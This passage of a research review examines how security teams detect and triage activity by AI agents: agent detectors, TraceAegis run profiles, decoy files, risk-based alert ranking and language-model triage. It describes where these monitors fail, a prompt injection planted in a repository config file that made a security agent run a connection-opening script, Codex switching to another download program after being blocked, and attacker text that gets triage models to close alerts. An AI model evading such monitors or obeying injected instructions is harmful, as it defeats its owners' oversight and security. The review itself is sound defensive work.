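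The perfect score in the last row needs qualifying, and Canale and Soulis warn that the test is too small to rank the detectors. The detector raised no false alarms on nine workloads, but its false-alarm rate on similar workloads could still be as high as about a third (the upper end of a 95 per cent interval). It caught two of the agents in only three of the five runs. When Canale and Soulis repeated the test with administrator rights, it caught 11 of the 12 agents.

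They had also corrected the detector after seeing earlier results. The first version wrongly flagged the loop with the inherited setting. The next version missed all four agents whose providers share their network addresses with other websites, because it looked up names incorrectly. The final version passes these tests, but the tests no longer show how it would do on cases its developers haven't seen.

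### Names that expire and connections that close

The shared addresses remain a problem even with the correction. Windows lists the numerical address of each connection but not the name of the service. Many model providers use a content-delivery network whose servers also carry traffic for unrelated sites, so the address alone is weak evidence that a program contacted a model provider. The detector therefore checks the DNS cache, where Windows briefly stores the names that programs have looked up.

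OpenAI's entries last at most 60 seconds, and those of the other three tested providers last up to 300. An agent that keeps its connection open doesn't need to look up the name again. In three six-minute trials, Canale and Soulis ran one such agent for each of the four providers and scanned every 15 seconds. The agents stayed connected throughout, but the detector couldn't identify any of the connections after 295 seconds. In normal use it scans once an hour, so it would usually miss an agent of this kind. Anthropic publishes an address range reserved for its service, which avoids the problem.

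Agents that close their connections between calls are hard to catch because a scan can run while the connection is closed. One synthetic agent made a call every ten seconds and disconnected five seconds after each one. The detector reported it in 15 of 40 scans run at random intervals (38 per cent). Only four of those scans found the connection and a shell open at the same time.

This would matter a lot to a team that wanted a separate queue for agents' alerts. Suppose the invented company from earlier labelled each alert by scanning for an agent at that moment, and its agents were as intermittent as this one. About six of the ten false alerts that agents cause each day would go to the queue for everyone else. Even if no misuse ran through agents, that queue's precision would fall from 29 per cent to below 1 per cent.

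Continuous recording should do better. Sysmon can log each name lookup together with the process that made it, so a rule could search for a process that looked up a model service and then started a shell. Canale and Soulis suggest this but didn't test it. Continuous recording might also catch the agent in their test that ran for five seconds and exited before the scan. It would probably still miss two other agents, one that used an unknown relay written into its code and one that ran in a Linux virtual machine whose processes aren't visible from Windows.

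### Rules learned from an agent's own runs

An organisation can avoid much of this guesswork by recording its agents' tool calls at a gateway. *TraceAegis* learns its profiles from such records. One of its test agents, which directs patients to hospital departments, reads the patient's symptoms, chooses a department and then fetches that department's checklist.

The system first arranges the agent's tools in levels by which calls lead to which others. Tools on the same level can run in any order, so a patient with ankle pain and anxiety may be referred to orthopaedics or psychiatry first. The system then cuts past runs into short sequences that follow these levels, and a language model summarises the conditions under which each sequence occurred. For example, referrals to orthopaedics may follow reports of knee or arm pain.

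A new run passes only if its sequences have occurred before and the learned conditions hold. If the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the order of the tools is familiar, but the run fails because it breaks a learned condition.

The developers tested *TraceAegis* on this agent and on one that handled purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each, they generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs followed a new, malicious sequence, and the other half followed a familiar sequence with something wrong in the details.

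Using the model DeepSeek-V3, *TraceAegis* found 96 per cent of the abnormal hospital runs, and 97 per cent of its alerts were correct. For the purchasing agent, both figures were 93 per cent. Without the learned rules, the same model found 78 per cent of the abnormal runs for the hospital agent and 76 per cent for the purchasing agent, although its alerts were about as accurate, with 94 and 95 per cent correct. The rules therefore mainly helped the system miss fewer abnormal runs.

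The high precision depends on how common abnormal runs were in the test. The published scores are consistent with a test set of 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs, in which about ten of the normal hospital runs set off a false alert, a benign firing rate of about 3 per cent. If only one run in 1,000 were abnormal, precision would fall to about 3 per cent, with about 35 false alerts for every true one.

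A technology company also tried the system on an agent that looks for security flaws in software. The agent normally works through five stages in a fixed order. In one attack, the company's testers hid instructions in a configuration file in a public code repository. When the agent read the file, it performed the last two stages in the wrong order and ran a script designed to open an outside connection. *TraceAegis* caught 132 of 140 planted anomalies in the agent's sequence of steps. The paper doesn't report the number of false alarms, so the trial provides little evidence about whether analysts would find the system practical to use.

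All three agents had a fairly fixed procedure, which is the best case for learning rules about order. A coding agent that does nearly everything through one shell tool would give the system much less to learn from.

### Approval of a tool and approval of an action

Recognising an agent, even perfectly, doesn't show whether its actions were permitted. Canale and Soulis' detector checks whether each tool is on the organisation's approved list. They argue that authorisation depends on identity and policy and can't be inferred from behaviour. But approval covers the whole tool, not each action, so an approved coding agent passes the check even while it copies every password on the laptop, and a script that only renames photographs fails if it isn't on the list.

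*TraceAegis* comes closer to detecting misuse because it examines what the agent did. But it looks for departures from past runs, so it can flag an agent carrying out a new but legitimate request and may miss one that habitually oversteps. Whether an action was permitted still depends on the agent's instructions and the owner's rules.

One way to avoid judging what is normal is to watch for acts that nobody has any reason or permission to perform. The benign firing rate of such a rule should be close to zero, and in principle it should stay there when agents arrive.

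### Decoys that nobody should touch

A decoy, or honeytoken, is a false item planted so that its use reveals an intruder. *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on generating decoys, traces the idea to Spitzner, who distinguished fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials. A later variant, the honeyword, is a false password stored in a password database. A thief who cracks the database can't tell which passwords are false, and trying to log in with a honeyword triggers an alert on the server.

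*Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (Ben Salem, 2012), a doctoral thesis from Salvatore Stolfo's group at Columbia University, tested how often people open decoy files by accident. The decoys looked like tax returns, medical records and card statements. Each carried a hidden tag calculated from the file's contents and a secret key. Whenever a program read, copied or compressed a file, monitoring software checked for a tag and raised an alert if the file was a decoy.

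In the first of two studies, 52 computer science students planted decoys on their own computers and then used the computers normally for about a week. They chose the decoys' names and locations, so they knew which files were false. One student called a file `TaxReturnSylvia.pdf` because he knew nobody named Sylvia. Ben Salem ignored alerts from the first hour, while the students were still arranging the files. The study also appeared in *Decoy Document Deployment for Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (2011).

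The 13 students with ten decoys each made 2 accidental openings in total. The total was 6 with 20 decoys, 9 with 30 and 24 with 40. Ben Salem concludes that false alarms grow faster than the number of decoys, though she says a longer study is needed. One student with 40 decoys caused nine of the false alarms, so the last figure may depend heavily on one person.

In the second study, 40 volunteers who didn't know about the decoys played intruders looking for financial information on somebody else's computer. All of them opened at least one decoy within ten minutes, and 17 did so in the first minute. Ten decoys were enough to catch all ten volunteers in the group that had that number, but detection took 3.6 minutes on average, compared with 1.2 to 1.6 minutes in the groups with more decoys. Ben Salem recommends 20 decoys as the best compromise.

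A decoy file's location mattered more than its content. One location attracted 28 of the volunteers and caused no false alarms among the students, while four others caused several false alarms and caught no volunteers. Although the volunteers were looking for financial information, they were more likely to open a medical file on the desktop than a payment receipt in a less visible folder.

Ben Salem describes the average of less than one false alarm per user per week as very encouraging. It may be for the owner of a single computer, but that rate would be unworkable in a large company. Two accidental openings by 13 students in a week are about one per 45 machine-days. At that rate, the invented company's 10,000 laptops would produce about 220 false alerts a day. Before agents arrived, that company's browser-password rule fired wrongly once in 100,000 machine-days. Two events are far too few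 for a precise estimate, and employees might open the decoy files by accident less often once they were used to them. But the experiment doesn't support the idea that decoy files are nearly free of false alarms.

Ben Salem also built a profile of how each user normally searches for files, reasoning that an intruder has to search more widely. The profile alone had a false-positive rate of 1.12 per cent, and using decoys to confirm its alerts lowered this to 0.77 per cent. The system judged activity in periods of two or five minutes, so even the lower rate would mean roughly one or two false alarms in eight hours of constant use. Slides about a later version from Allure Security Technology, which has an exclusive licence for two of the Columbia patents, give a rate of one false alarm per 40-hour week, which would be 2,000 every working day across 10,000 laptops.

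### When software does the searching

Software probably caused some of the students' false alarms. Decoys in the music folder produced the second-highest number, and Ben Salem thinks media players were the most likely cause. The students knew which files were false, but a media player searching for new songs would still open them to identify them. She expected the same problem with desktop search tools, so she had those tools index the decoys before the second study.

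Like the media player, an AI agent acts for someone who knows about the decoys, but it has no information about them. If a developer asks an agent to find where a password is set, the agent may search the text of every file in the home folder. That single command would open the decoys too and could set off all of them. Listing only the file names would not set off any.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often agents open decoy files, so the size of the problem is unknown. Even if each of the invented company's 1,000 agents searched a folder containing decoys only once in 100 days, ten laptops a day would raise false alerts, as many as with the browser-password rule. A company could easily measure the rate by planting decoys on some developers' machines, recording which process opened each one, and comparing days with and without an agent.

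The human results don't help much in predicting how agents will respond to decoys. Of the decoys that Ben Salem's volunteers opened, they found 88 per cent by browsing through folders and only 12 per cent with a search tool. An agent may well find most files by searching, in which case putting a decoy in a conspicuous place on the desktop would make little difference.

Another of the Columbia group's ideas might also work less well with AI agents. In *Lost in Translation*, Voris, Boggs and Stolfo note that false alarms from decoys interrupt legitimate work. They propose writing the decoys in a foreign language, with a few tempting company names or login details left recognisable. Employees have little reason to open a document in a language they can't read, but a language model can often read it easily.

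Adding a media player to the list of programs that Ben Salem's monitoring software ignores probably does little harm, but adding an agent would stop the decoys from reacting to it even when an attacker controls it. Telling the agent which files are decoys has a similar drawback, because anyone who takes control of the agent could find out too.

It may be better to place a decoy file where the agent is not permitted to work. If a coding agent is supposed to work only inside one project folder, a decoy elsewhere on the laptop should stay untouched during permitted work. If the agent opens it, the alert shows that the agent has left its folder, whether or not it meant harm.

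### False credentials and forbidden actions

A false credential triggers an alert only when somebody tries to log in with it, so an agent can search widely, and even read a file containing a false database password, without triggering one. If the agent then tries the password, it has gone beyond looking, and most owners would want to know even if no hostile instruction was involved.

Ben Salem makes a related distinction between outsiders and insiders. Someone who has taken over another person's account has no legitimate reason to use the machine, so opening a decoy is evidence of an attack. An insider has legitimate access, so opening a file proves little until they use or remove the information. The same is true of an agent. A false credential also has to be more convincing than a decoy file. Opening the file triggers the alert even if the intruder then sees that it is fake, but an intruder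 who recognises a false password won't use it.

An owner can also forbid certain actions. Every correctly detected violation is then a true alert, as with the invented company's ban on decrypting browser passwords, but forbidding an action doesn't reduce the number of alerts. Alerting on violations therefore works best when another control already prevents most of them.

Forbidden actions are also difficult to list in full. According to *TraceAegis*, writing comprehensive rules for agents takes a lot of manual work and still leaves gaps that attacks can get through. A ban on downloading files with certutil is easy to check, but Codex switched to another program within seconds of being blocked. A rule about the result, such as a new program arriving from an unapproved site, would cover both tools but is harder to write as a test on a single log record.

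A ban that applies only to agents also depends on recognising them. If the browser-password rule covers agents but not employees' own scripts, it will miss any agent that the detector fails to identify and raise a false alert for any script mistaken for an agent. A decoy account that nobody is allowed to use avoids this problem, because any login to it deserves investigation, whether by a person, a script or an agent.

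## Experiments on ranking and triaging alerts

A decoy account gets so few logins that analysts can investigate every one. Rules that agents trigger every day produce too many hits for that, so the security software scores each hit instead of raising an alert, then ranks users and machines by their total scores. Analysts read the list from the top and stop when they reach their alert budget, the number of false alerts they can read in a day.

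Risk-based alerting, as practitioners call it, adds up the scores of the rule hits on each machine and ranks machines by the total. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic may each be harmless, but if all three occur on one machine on the same day, malware may have arrived in a document and begun sending data out. If these hits scored, say, 20, 30 and 30 points, the machine would total 80 and rank above one with a single 50-point hit.

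The method dates from 2018 and is most popular among users of Splunk's software. Some of them have given talks at Splunk's conferences reporting large gains, such as a rise from 7 to 33 per cent in the share of alerts that were true. But each talk describes one deployment, and teams whose projects failed are less likely to give talks.

### Five reasons to rank an alert higher

Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested the method more systematically. They collected the scoring rules that Splunk and its users recommend, reduced most of them to three hypotheses about how attacks differ from ordinary work (accumulation, variety and rarity), and added two of their own, severity and aperiodicity. They score single alerts instead of users or machines, because an analyst who saw a high total would still have to read the alerts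 behind it.

| Hypothesis | An alert scores higher when | Average AUROC alone | Average best weight in the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | the rule's author gave it a higher level | 0.72 | 12% |
| Accumulation | the same machine has many alerts within a minute | 0.81 | 24% |
| Variety | many different rules fire on the same machine within an hour | 0.87 | 44% |
| Rarity | its rule fires seldom within a day | 0.48 | 10% |
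| Aperiodicity | its rule fires at irregular times within a day | 0.57 | 10% |

AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. The table shows averages over eight datasets. A weighted average of all five scores reached an AUROC of 0.92. To keep the test fair, Uetz and colleagues took the weights for each dataset from the other seven.

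A rare attack can produce very common alerts, which helps explain why rarity did no better than chance. In one dataset, web-server errors from a two-minute attack made up 31 per cent of all alerts, and successful mail logins made up another 62 per cent. The errors came in dense bursts, so they looked more common than the logins within the time window, and the rarity score wrongly ranked the logins as rarer.

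In a dataset with 44 true and 9,142 false alerts, the top tenth of the combined ranking contained 43 of the true ones, compared with about 29 when alerts were ranked by severity. In another dataset, with 51 true and 1,768 false alerts, the top tenth contained 50 of the true ones, compared with about 8 when ranked by severity. A team reading the whole top tenth of the first dataset would still have had to read about 240 alerts a day, 95 per cent of them false, although it could stop earlier if most of the true alerts were near the top.

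These figures count alerts, and each dataset contains only one staged attack scenario. An analyst who reads 29 of an attack's 44 alerts has probably noticed the attack, so ranking may increase the number of attacks detected by much less than it increases the number of alerts found. Only one dataset has real background activity, from 44 servers at a software company. The background activity in the others came from simulated users.

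The ranking is also slow. The best version uses alerts from both before and after the one it scores, so a one-hour window requires a half-hour wait. When Uetz and colleagues limited it to earlier alerts, the average AUROC fell to 0.75, hardly better than the 0.72 for severity alone. They call the delay manageable, but a team that wants to stop a theft in progress would lose most of the benefit.

### How agents could upset the ranking

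None of the eight datasets contains activity by AI agents, so any effect of agents on these scores is an inference. Variety, which has the largest weight, seems the most likely to be affected. It is based on the idea that a harmless software change usually triggers one or two rules repeatedly, whereas a multi-step attack triggers many. But coding agents also work in several steps, and the Claude Code session that Elastic examined triggered several different rules, so a variety score would have ranked its alerts higher.

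Accumulation would rise when an agent retries an action, as Codex did when it spent ten minutes trying to download an installer. Severity ratings would mislead analysts when harmless software triggers a high-severity rule, as the Claude Desktop installer did with a rule named after ransomware. Ranking by aperiodicity relies on the assumption that harmless automation runs on a schedule, like a nightly backup, but a coding agent starts whenever a developer asks for something.

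If alerts are ranked by rarity, the agents' unusual commands could rank too high in the first days after a rollout, when they are still rare in the company's records. Once those commands become common, a real theft that uses one of them could rank too low.

The overall effect may be small where agents cause few alerts (0.43 per cent in Fishbein's review). However, a few false alerts with high scores can use up the whole review capacity of a team that reads only the top of a list. Uetz and colleagues have published their software and seven of the datasets, so somebody could add recorded agent sessions and measure the change.

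### A simulated fleet with a budget of ten false alerts

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, by Canale, counts detected attacks instead of alerts and applies a fixed alert budget. It simulates a company modelled on public descriptions of Google's systems, with 200 people, no AI agents, 343 devices, two server clusters and about 415,000 log events a day from 35 sources. The simulation includes 26 types of attack, such as an engineer using emergency access when there is no emergency, and labelled harmless work that resembles an attack, such as incident response and nightly backups.

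In each of ten 36-hour runs, the detectors learned for 12 hours, and Canale scored them on the other 24. The main measure is the number of attacks found, taking a detector's alerts in order of score, before the false alerts exceed ten a day.

| Method | False alerts a day | Attacks found | Attacks found within ten false alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Behaviour baselines | 317 | 56% | 7% |
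| Combined scores, no rarity weighting | 290 | 62% | 10% |
| Combined scores, rarity weighting | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| Rules with exclusions | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Rules with exclusions and baselines, rarity weighting | 11 | 63% | 63% |
| The same, with links between identities | 19 | 71% | 71% |

"Signatures" here are 29 tests that each examine one event at a time, like the certutil rule. They found more attacks than any other method in the table, but raised 4,640 false alerts a day in a company of 200 people. They also gave analysts no useful way to decide which alerts to read first, so they found no attacks within the budget. Behaviour baselines had the same problem to a lesser degree.

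The most useful comparison is with rules that a SOC has maintained. Canale imitated maintenance by adding exclusions for the machines and accounts where a rule fired on harmless activity during the first 12 hours. Those rules found 52 per cent of attacks within the budget, so ranking improved on them by 11 to 19 percentage points. Adding up the scores, as in the PDF-reader example, found only 2 per cent, probably because hits from common rules pile up on busy machines until their totals exceed those of machines under attack.

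The budget measure slightly overstates performance because its cut-off is set using knowledge of which alerts are false. When Canale fixed the thresholds in advance, the rarity-weighted methods with exclusions found about as many attacks, but between two and four of the seven test runs exceeded ten false alerts a day. The simulated company also has about 35 attacks a day, which makes recall easier to measure but makes the precision results a poor guide to precision in a real company.

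The last row of the table comes from passing part of each score to linked identities. For example, a suspicious event on a laptop also raises the risk scores of its owner and of the server session that the owner opened. Passing scores on in this way raised recall within the budget from 62 to 81 per cent for attacks that crossed several layers of the infrastructure, such as administration and the servers, but made little difference for attacks confined to one layer.

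The rarity-weighted method depends on knowing which identities belong together. When Canale withheld the list of who owned which device, the method's false alerts rose from 31 to 51 a day, because the person and the laptop each raised an alert. An agent that works under several unlinked identities could increase false alerts in the same way.

### How the rarity weight mutes a rule

The rarity-weighted methods discount a hit according to how often its rule fires, and then combine the discounted hits into a risk for each user or machine:

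```
w = s / (1 + f / 10)
r becomes 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − w)
```

Here s is the hit's original score, f is the number of times a day the rule fires across the company, w is the resulting weight and r is the risk. The second formula keeps the risk below 1 however many hits arrive, and the risk halves every six hours. The system raises an alert when the risk reaches 0.7 and either at least two different signals contributed or one hit has a weight of 0.5 or more.

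A rule with a score of 0.9 has a weight of 0.82 if it fires once a day, so one hit is enough for an alert. At three firings a day, a single hit is no longer enough. At fifty, the rule's weight is 0.15, and it would take eight hits in quick succession to reach a risk of 0.7. Even then, an alert would also require a second kind of signal.

The formula doesn't distinguish between harmless hits and real misuse. Suppose the invented company's browser-password rule also has a score of 0.9. Before agents arrive, it fires about once a week and has a weight of 0.89. Afterwards it fires ten times a day, and the weight falls to 0.45. If a thief then decrypts the passwords on an accountant's laptop, the hit no longer raises an alert by itself, even though nothing has changed in the accounts department and 29 per cent of the rule's alerts there would still be true.

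Counting the rule's firings separately for agents and for everyone else would restore its weight on the accountant's laptop to 0.89. Canale did not test this change, and the rule would still have little weight in detecting misuse through agents.

The number 10 in the formula also suits a particular size of company, because a rule with the same firing rate per person fires fifty times as often among 10,000 people as among the simulated 200. When Canale made the simulated company ten times larger, one ranking method found 32 per cent of attacks within ten false alerts a day, down from 62 per cent. The paper attributes the drop to each attack competing with ten times as much noise for the same budget, but lower rarity weights may also have contributed.

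A separate test, with new software instead of agents, shows how strong the muting can be. Rarity weighting found 70 per cent of attacks that used a new malicious program when no other new programs arrived. It found 5 per cent when employees also ran 300 new harmless programs a day. False alerts rose only from 38.0 to 38.5 a day, so an analyst watching the queue would have had no reason to suspect that the rule was missing more attacks.

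A classifier that examined the program files found 95 per cent of the same attacks, with 1.6 false alerts a day. But when the harmless programs came from a set of development tools that the classifier hadn't seen in training, its false alerts rose to 57 a day. Agents that compile their own programs might create either problem.

A longer memory doesn't solve the problem. When Canale increased the half-life of risk from one hour to 24, false alerts rose from about 10 to 120 a day, and recall within the budget fell from 56 to 33 per cent. Harmless hits accumulated faster than evidence of attacks. An agent that works all day would presumably make this worse. But a short memory helps intruders who act slowly, so the paper suggests a separate detector for them.

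### Drift, new attacks and real logs

Both methods still worked fairly well when the simulated company went through ordinary changes. Canale added a service launch, a reorganisation and a holiday. False alerts rose from 317 to 393 a day with behaviour baselines and from 30 to 35 with rarity weighting, whose recall within the budget fell from 49 to 44 per cent. These changes are milder than the arrival of a new agent that alters what developers' laptops do every day. The test with 300 new programs is probably a better guide to that case.

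New attacks caused a much larger loss. Canale wrote the rules and their exclusions with 16 types of attack in mind and added the other ten types later. The rules with exclusions found 85 per cent of the familiar attacks but only 22 per cent of the new ones. Ranking with links between identities found 97 per cent of the familiar attacks and 30 per cent of the new ones. The paper summarises this as a loss of two thirds, though the exact loss is slightly larger.

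Excessive tuning explains only part of that loss. Three of the ten new attack types involved copying unusually large amounts of data. This was visible in only one log, and none of the methods that worked within a budget had a baseline for it. After Canale added baselines for each table and hour of the day, the system found 29 of these 39 attacks without raising more false alerts. A team that added a missing baseline after an incident could expect a similar improvement, but only for that kind of incident. Misuse through agents is new to most companies, so a ranking that performs well on their past incidents may perform badly on it.

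The results on real logs were poor. Canale replayed 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which contain 1.05 billion events and include the activity of a team hired to simulate an intrusion. The baselines flagged first-time combinations of user and machine 32,000 times a day, because real users often log in to new machines. Rarity weighting then gave these signals almost no weight. With a limit of ten false alerts a day, only one version detected any of the intrusion. It raised a single correct alert, whose evidence covered 19 of the 169 intrusion cases.

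On detailed records from a real FreeBSD machine, the method that links related entities found all three labelled attacks about two minutes after they began, but it produced 109 false alerts a day. No method found any of the attacks within the budget.

The Los Alamos login records come from a single log source and include no list of who owns which machine, whereas the simulation supplies 35 sources and complete lists. A real company would fall between the two, and an outside firm's agent that leaves only login records would be close to the Los Alamos case.

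### Letting a language model close alerts

Even a good ranking leaves false alerts near the top, so a language model can read the alerts and dismiss those that look harmless. Fishbein's review of automatic triage contains hardly any known attacks, so it can't show how many attacks a model would wrongly dismiss. Researchers can measure this in a simulation because its designer knows where every attack is.

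Canale gave a model each alert from the rarity-weighted ranking, up to 25 of the events behind it, and facts such as the person's role and usual hours. If the model labelled an alert benign with a stated confidence of at least 0.7, the system closed it. Before this triage, the ranking had detected 39 of 73 attacks, with about 33 false alerts a day.

The two models tested, Google's small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the larger Gemini 4, removed about 90 per cent of the false alerts. But flash-lite also removed every alert for 17 of the 39 detected attacks (44 per cent) from the analysts' queue, and Gemini 4 did so for 12 (31 per cent).

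At the same rates, the invented company would get one false alert a day instead of ten, but it would catch only 45 to 55 per cent of misuse instead of 80 per cent. The model would close between 510 and 730 false alerts for every real case it closed. If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alert, flash-lite would barely be worth using, and Gemini 4 would have a modest advantage. The company would need to know these rates in advance, but it sees a real case only about once every 20 days.

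Training a model specifically for triage didn't reliably help. Canale trained a small open model on labelled alerts, then with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrongly closed 36 per cent of alerts from attack types it hadn't seen. Afterwards, it wrongly closed between 43 and 86 per cent across six training runs. A second pass of ordinary training on the labelled alerts, without reinforcement learning, lowered the share to 13 per cent.

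The rewards may explain part of this. Closing a false alert earned 1 point and closing an attack lost 1. Sending an alert for review earned 0.5 if it was an attack and nothing if it was false. If p is the probability of an attack, the expected rewards are

```
close:   (1 − p) × 1 − p × 1  =  1 − 2p
review:  p × 0.5              =  0.5p
```

Closing an alert therefore earns a higher expected reward whenever p, the probability that it is a real attack, is below 0.4. This means the rewards effectively treated a missed attack as only 1.5 times as bad as a false alert. If a missed attack were 500 times as bad, closing should be the better choice only when p is below about 0.002. However, penalising closed attacks more heavily gave mixed results, and the paper presents its explanation as a hypothesis.

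A triage model can also be manipulated, because some of the text it reads comes from the people it is supposed to detect. Canale told the models to treat every field as untrusted data, but an attacker who adapted the text could still get some alerts closed. Gemini 4 resisted this better than flash-lite.

### What a fixed policy recovers

A fixed policy limits the model's decisions. In the first version, the model could close an alert only if its reported confidence was at least 0.9 and the alert's risk was below 0.9. With flash-lite, this recovered 6 of the 17 lost attacks, but analysts still lost 11 of the 39 attacks that the ranking had found. False alerts rose from 2.7 to 7.3 a day.

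The complete system did much better. It uses the ranking with links between identities, sends rare and severe hits straight to analysts, and shows the model only alerts with a risk below 0.9. In three two-day simulations, the ranking found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's output. Gemini 4 did not completely close any of the other 25, and it reduced false alerts from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new simulations, however, it removed four attacks from the queue entirely.

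Most of the improvement came from the ranking. In one simulation, Gemini 4 kept 37 per cent of attacks when given alerts from the simpler rarity-weighted ranking and 67 per cent with the better one, with the same number of false alerts. Limiting which alerts the model could close kept only about four more attacks across the three simulations and added 2.5 false alerts a day.

The better ranking helped partly because it produced several alerts for each attack. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of attacks, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. Misuse by an agent may give fewer chances for detection. If an agent reads a password once and sends it through an approved service, it may trigger only one alert, and closing that alert would mean missing the misuse.

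Rarity weighting could also weaken the policy's protection. The policy lets an alert bypass the model only if its risk is high, and rarity weighting assigns little risk to a rule that agents trigger all day. If a theft triggers the same rule, the model is therefore more likely to be allowed to close the alert. Canale didn't test rarity weighting with this policy.

A limit based on confidence works only if a model's stated confidence reflects how likely its answer is to be correct. The specially trained models gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer because all their training examples used that number. The confidence limit therefore had no effect on them, and only the risk limit protected any attacks.

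### Giving the model more evidence

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, had a model look for more evidence about an unclear alert, as an analyst would. They invented an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour" and supplied 30 minutes of logs from a simulated web server. The model first saw a short overview of network events. It could then choose from several prepared database queries, write one of its own and search the text logs for keywords. In further calls, the same model summarised the results and gave a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, with one more round of searching if necessary.

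The experiment used four fairly small models, each run 100 times on logs from an attack and 100 times on logs without one. With only the overview, no model labelled the attack malicious. With the searches, the models labelled it malicious in 81 to 100 per cent of runs and benign in only 7 of 400.

The results on harmless logs varied much more. Claude 3 Haiku classified them as benign in 89 per cent of runs, Qwen3 in 85 and Gemma 3 in 52. GPT-5-mini caught the attack every time but labelled all the harmless logs "uncertain". If uncertain cases go to an analyst, it would have saved no work on false alerts. A test that reported only the results on attacks would not have shown this.

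The 800 runs used two extracts from the logs, so they measure how consistently a model handles the same case and give little information about other cases. The attack was also easy to recognise, with 286 failed logins for one user, and the models' instructions listed repeated login failures among the things to look for. Eilertsen and colleagues describe the system as a proof of concept.

Canale tried a similar approach on the simulated company's more varied attacks and found a smaller benefit. When Gemini 4 could look up events itself, the number of detected attacks left without an alert fell from 12 of 39 to 9, but false alerts rose from 3.3 to 9.3 a day.

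Neither study gave its models a record of an agent's instructions and the text the agent had read. Such a record would help a triage model recognise an injected instruction, but it would also expose that model to the hostile text that had misled the agent.

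## What the history of public rule collections shows about exclusions

Ranking and triage affect an alert after a rule has fired, but a team can also change the rule itself, usually by adding an exclusion. Organisations normally keep their own rules secret, but SigmaHQ publishes every version of its collection, so anyone can see which exclusions its maintainers have added since 2016 and which remain.

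### Two ways to silence a rule

Dhananjeyan and U print two edits by Florian Roth, one of the authors of the certutil rule. The first, from December 2022, changed a rule that fires when somebody deletes or disables an important scheduled task in Windows. Upgrades of Windows Defender delete its tasks and then put them back, so every upgrade set off the rule. In simplified form, with a plus for each new line and a minus for the deleted one, the edit was:

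```
  selection:
      EventID: 4699 (task deleted) or 4701 (task disabled)
      TaskName contains one of seven names
+ filter:
+     SubjectUserName ends with $
- condition: selection
+ condition: selection and not filter
```

An account name that ends in a dollar sign belongs to a machine rather than a person. The rule still covers the same seven names, but it now ignores anything a machine account does to them. This exclusion is broader than its purpose requires, because software other than Defender also runs under machine accounts.

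The second edit, from November 2021, changed a rule against password theft, which fires when a program reads the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins. The rule already had a list of programs to ignore, and Roth added one more:

```
  filter1:
      SourceImage:
          - C:\WINDOWS\system32\taskmgr.exe
          - (two Malwarebytes programs)
+         - C:\WINDOWS\system32\taskhostw.exe
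```

Nothing else in the file changed. A method that compares rule structure breaks each version into conditions joined by AND, OR and NOT, then looks for added, removed or moved conditions. Sigma treats a list of any length under one field as a single condition, so both versions have the same structure. To recognise the narrowing, a method has to compare the entries in the list. It also has to check whether the list is under a NOT, because adding a name to an excluded list makes the rule fire less often instead of more.

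### Counting exclusions over nine years

Dhananjeyan and U used rule histories that Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, had prepared for an earlier study. Of 4,204 Sigma rules, 2,355 had changed their detection logic at least once, in 8,234 revisions over about nine years. For each revision, Dhananjeyan and U compared three counts before and after: the excluded conditions (E), the values listed in them (V), and the conditions that select events (S). A revision counts as a narrowing if

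```
(E rose, or E stayed the same and V rose)  and  S did not rise
```

A withdrawal is the reverse, in which the exclusions shrink and S doesn't rise. The requirement about S exists because maintainers sometimes add an exclusion along with new coverage. In one revision, they extended a rule to cover an additional event and added a NOT so that the new part wouldn't fire on empty fields. The rule then had more exclusions but also caught more.

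By this test, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the additions, 503 (31 per cent) were edits of the second kind, which append a value to an existing list. All the additions were in 524 rules, so more than three quarters of the revised rules never gained an exclusion. Maintainers changed the exclusions in 559 rules, of which 481 ended with more than they started with and 37 with fewer.

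To check the test, one of the authors labelled 120 revisions by hand without seeing the maintainers' messages. He couldn't decide 27 of them. Among the revisions the test had classified as narrowings, he could decide 58 and agreed with 48, a precision of 0.828. The estimated recall of 0.911 is less certain because it assumes, based on 13 hand-labelled examples, that the test missed no narrowings among the 5,861 revisions where it detected no change to the exclusions. If 5 per cent of those revisions were narrowings, recall would be about 0.76. A rate that high is unlikely, since hardly any of them should contain a new exclusion, but a second person's labels would help.

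The maintainers' messages provide an independent check. Words such as "false positive" or "noisy" appear in 31 per cent of the messages for narrowings that Dhananjeyan and U could match to a single change, compared with 3 per cent of messages for unrelated revisions.

Recorded withdrawals of exclusions may reflect real changes less often than recorded additions do. In one rule that Dhananjeyan and U followed closely, 24 of 27 exclusions were still in force, and the maintainers had replaced the other three with equivalents that were spelled differently.

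### How long an exclusion lasts

Many exclusions are recent, so nobody knows yet how long they will last. An average over those that maintainers have already removed would include only the short-lived ones. Long and Evans report that when the next commit reversed a Sigma edit, it did so after a median of 114.5 hours, but this figure omits edits that nobody reversed.

Dhananjeyan and U therefore used the Kaplan-Meier method, which is common in medical research. It divides time into steps, calculates the share of exclusions under observation that survived each step, and multiplies the shares. Suppose a study follows 100 exclusions and maintainers remove 10 in the first year. Another 40 are only a year old when the study ends, so they are left out of the calculation for the second year. If maintainers remove 5 of the remaining 50 in that year, estimated survival after two years is 0.9 × 0.9,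 or 81 per cent. Counting all 85 exclusions that were never removed as two-year survivors would give 85 per cent, which is too high because 40 of them have not yet been through a second year.

Among the 1,584 Sigma exclusions with a usable duration, an estimated 93.3 per cent survived for six months, 89.9 per cent for one year and 86.7 per cent for three years. About three quarters of the removals came within the first year.

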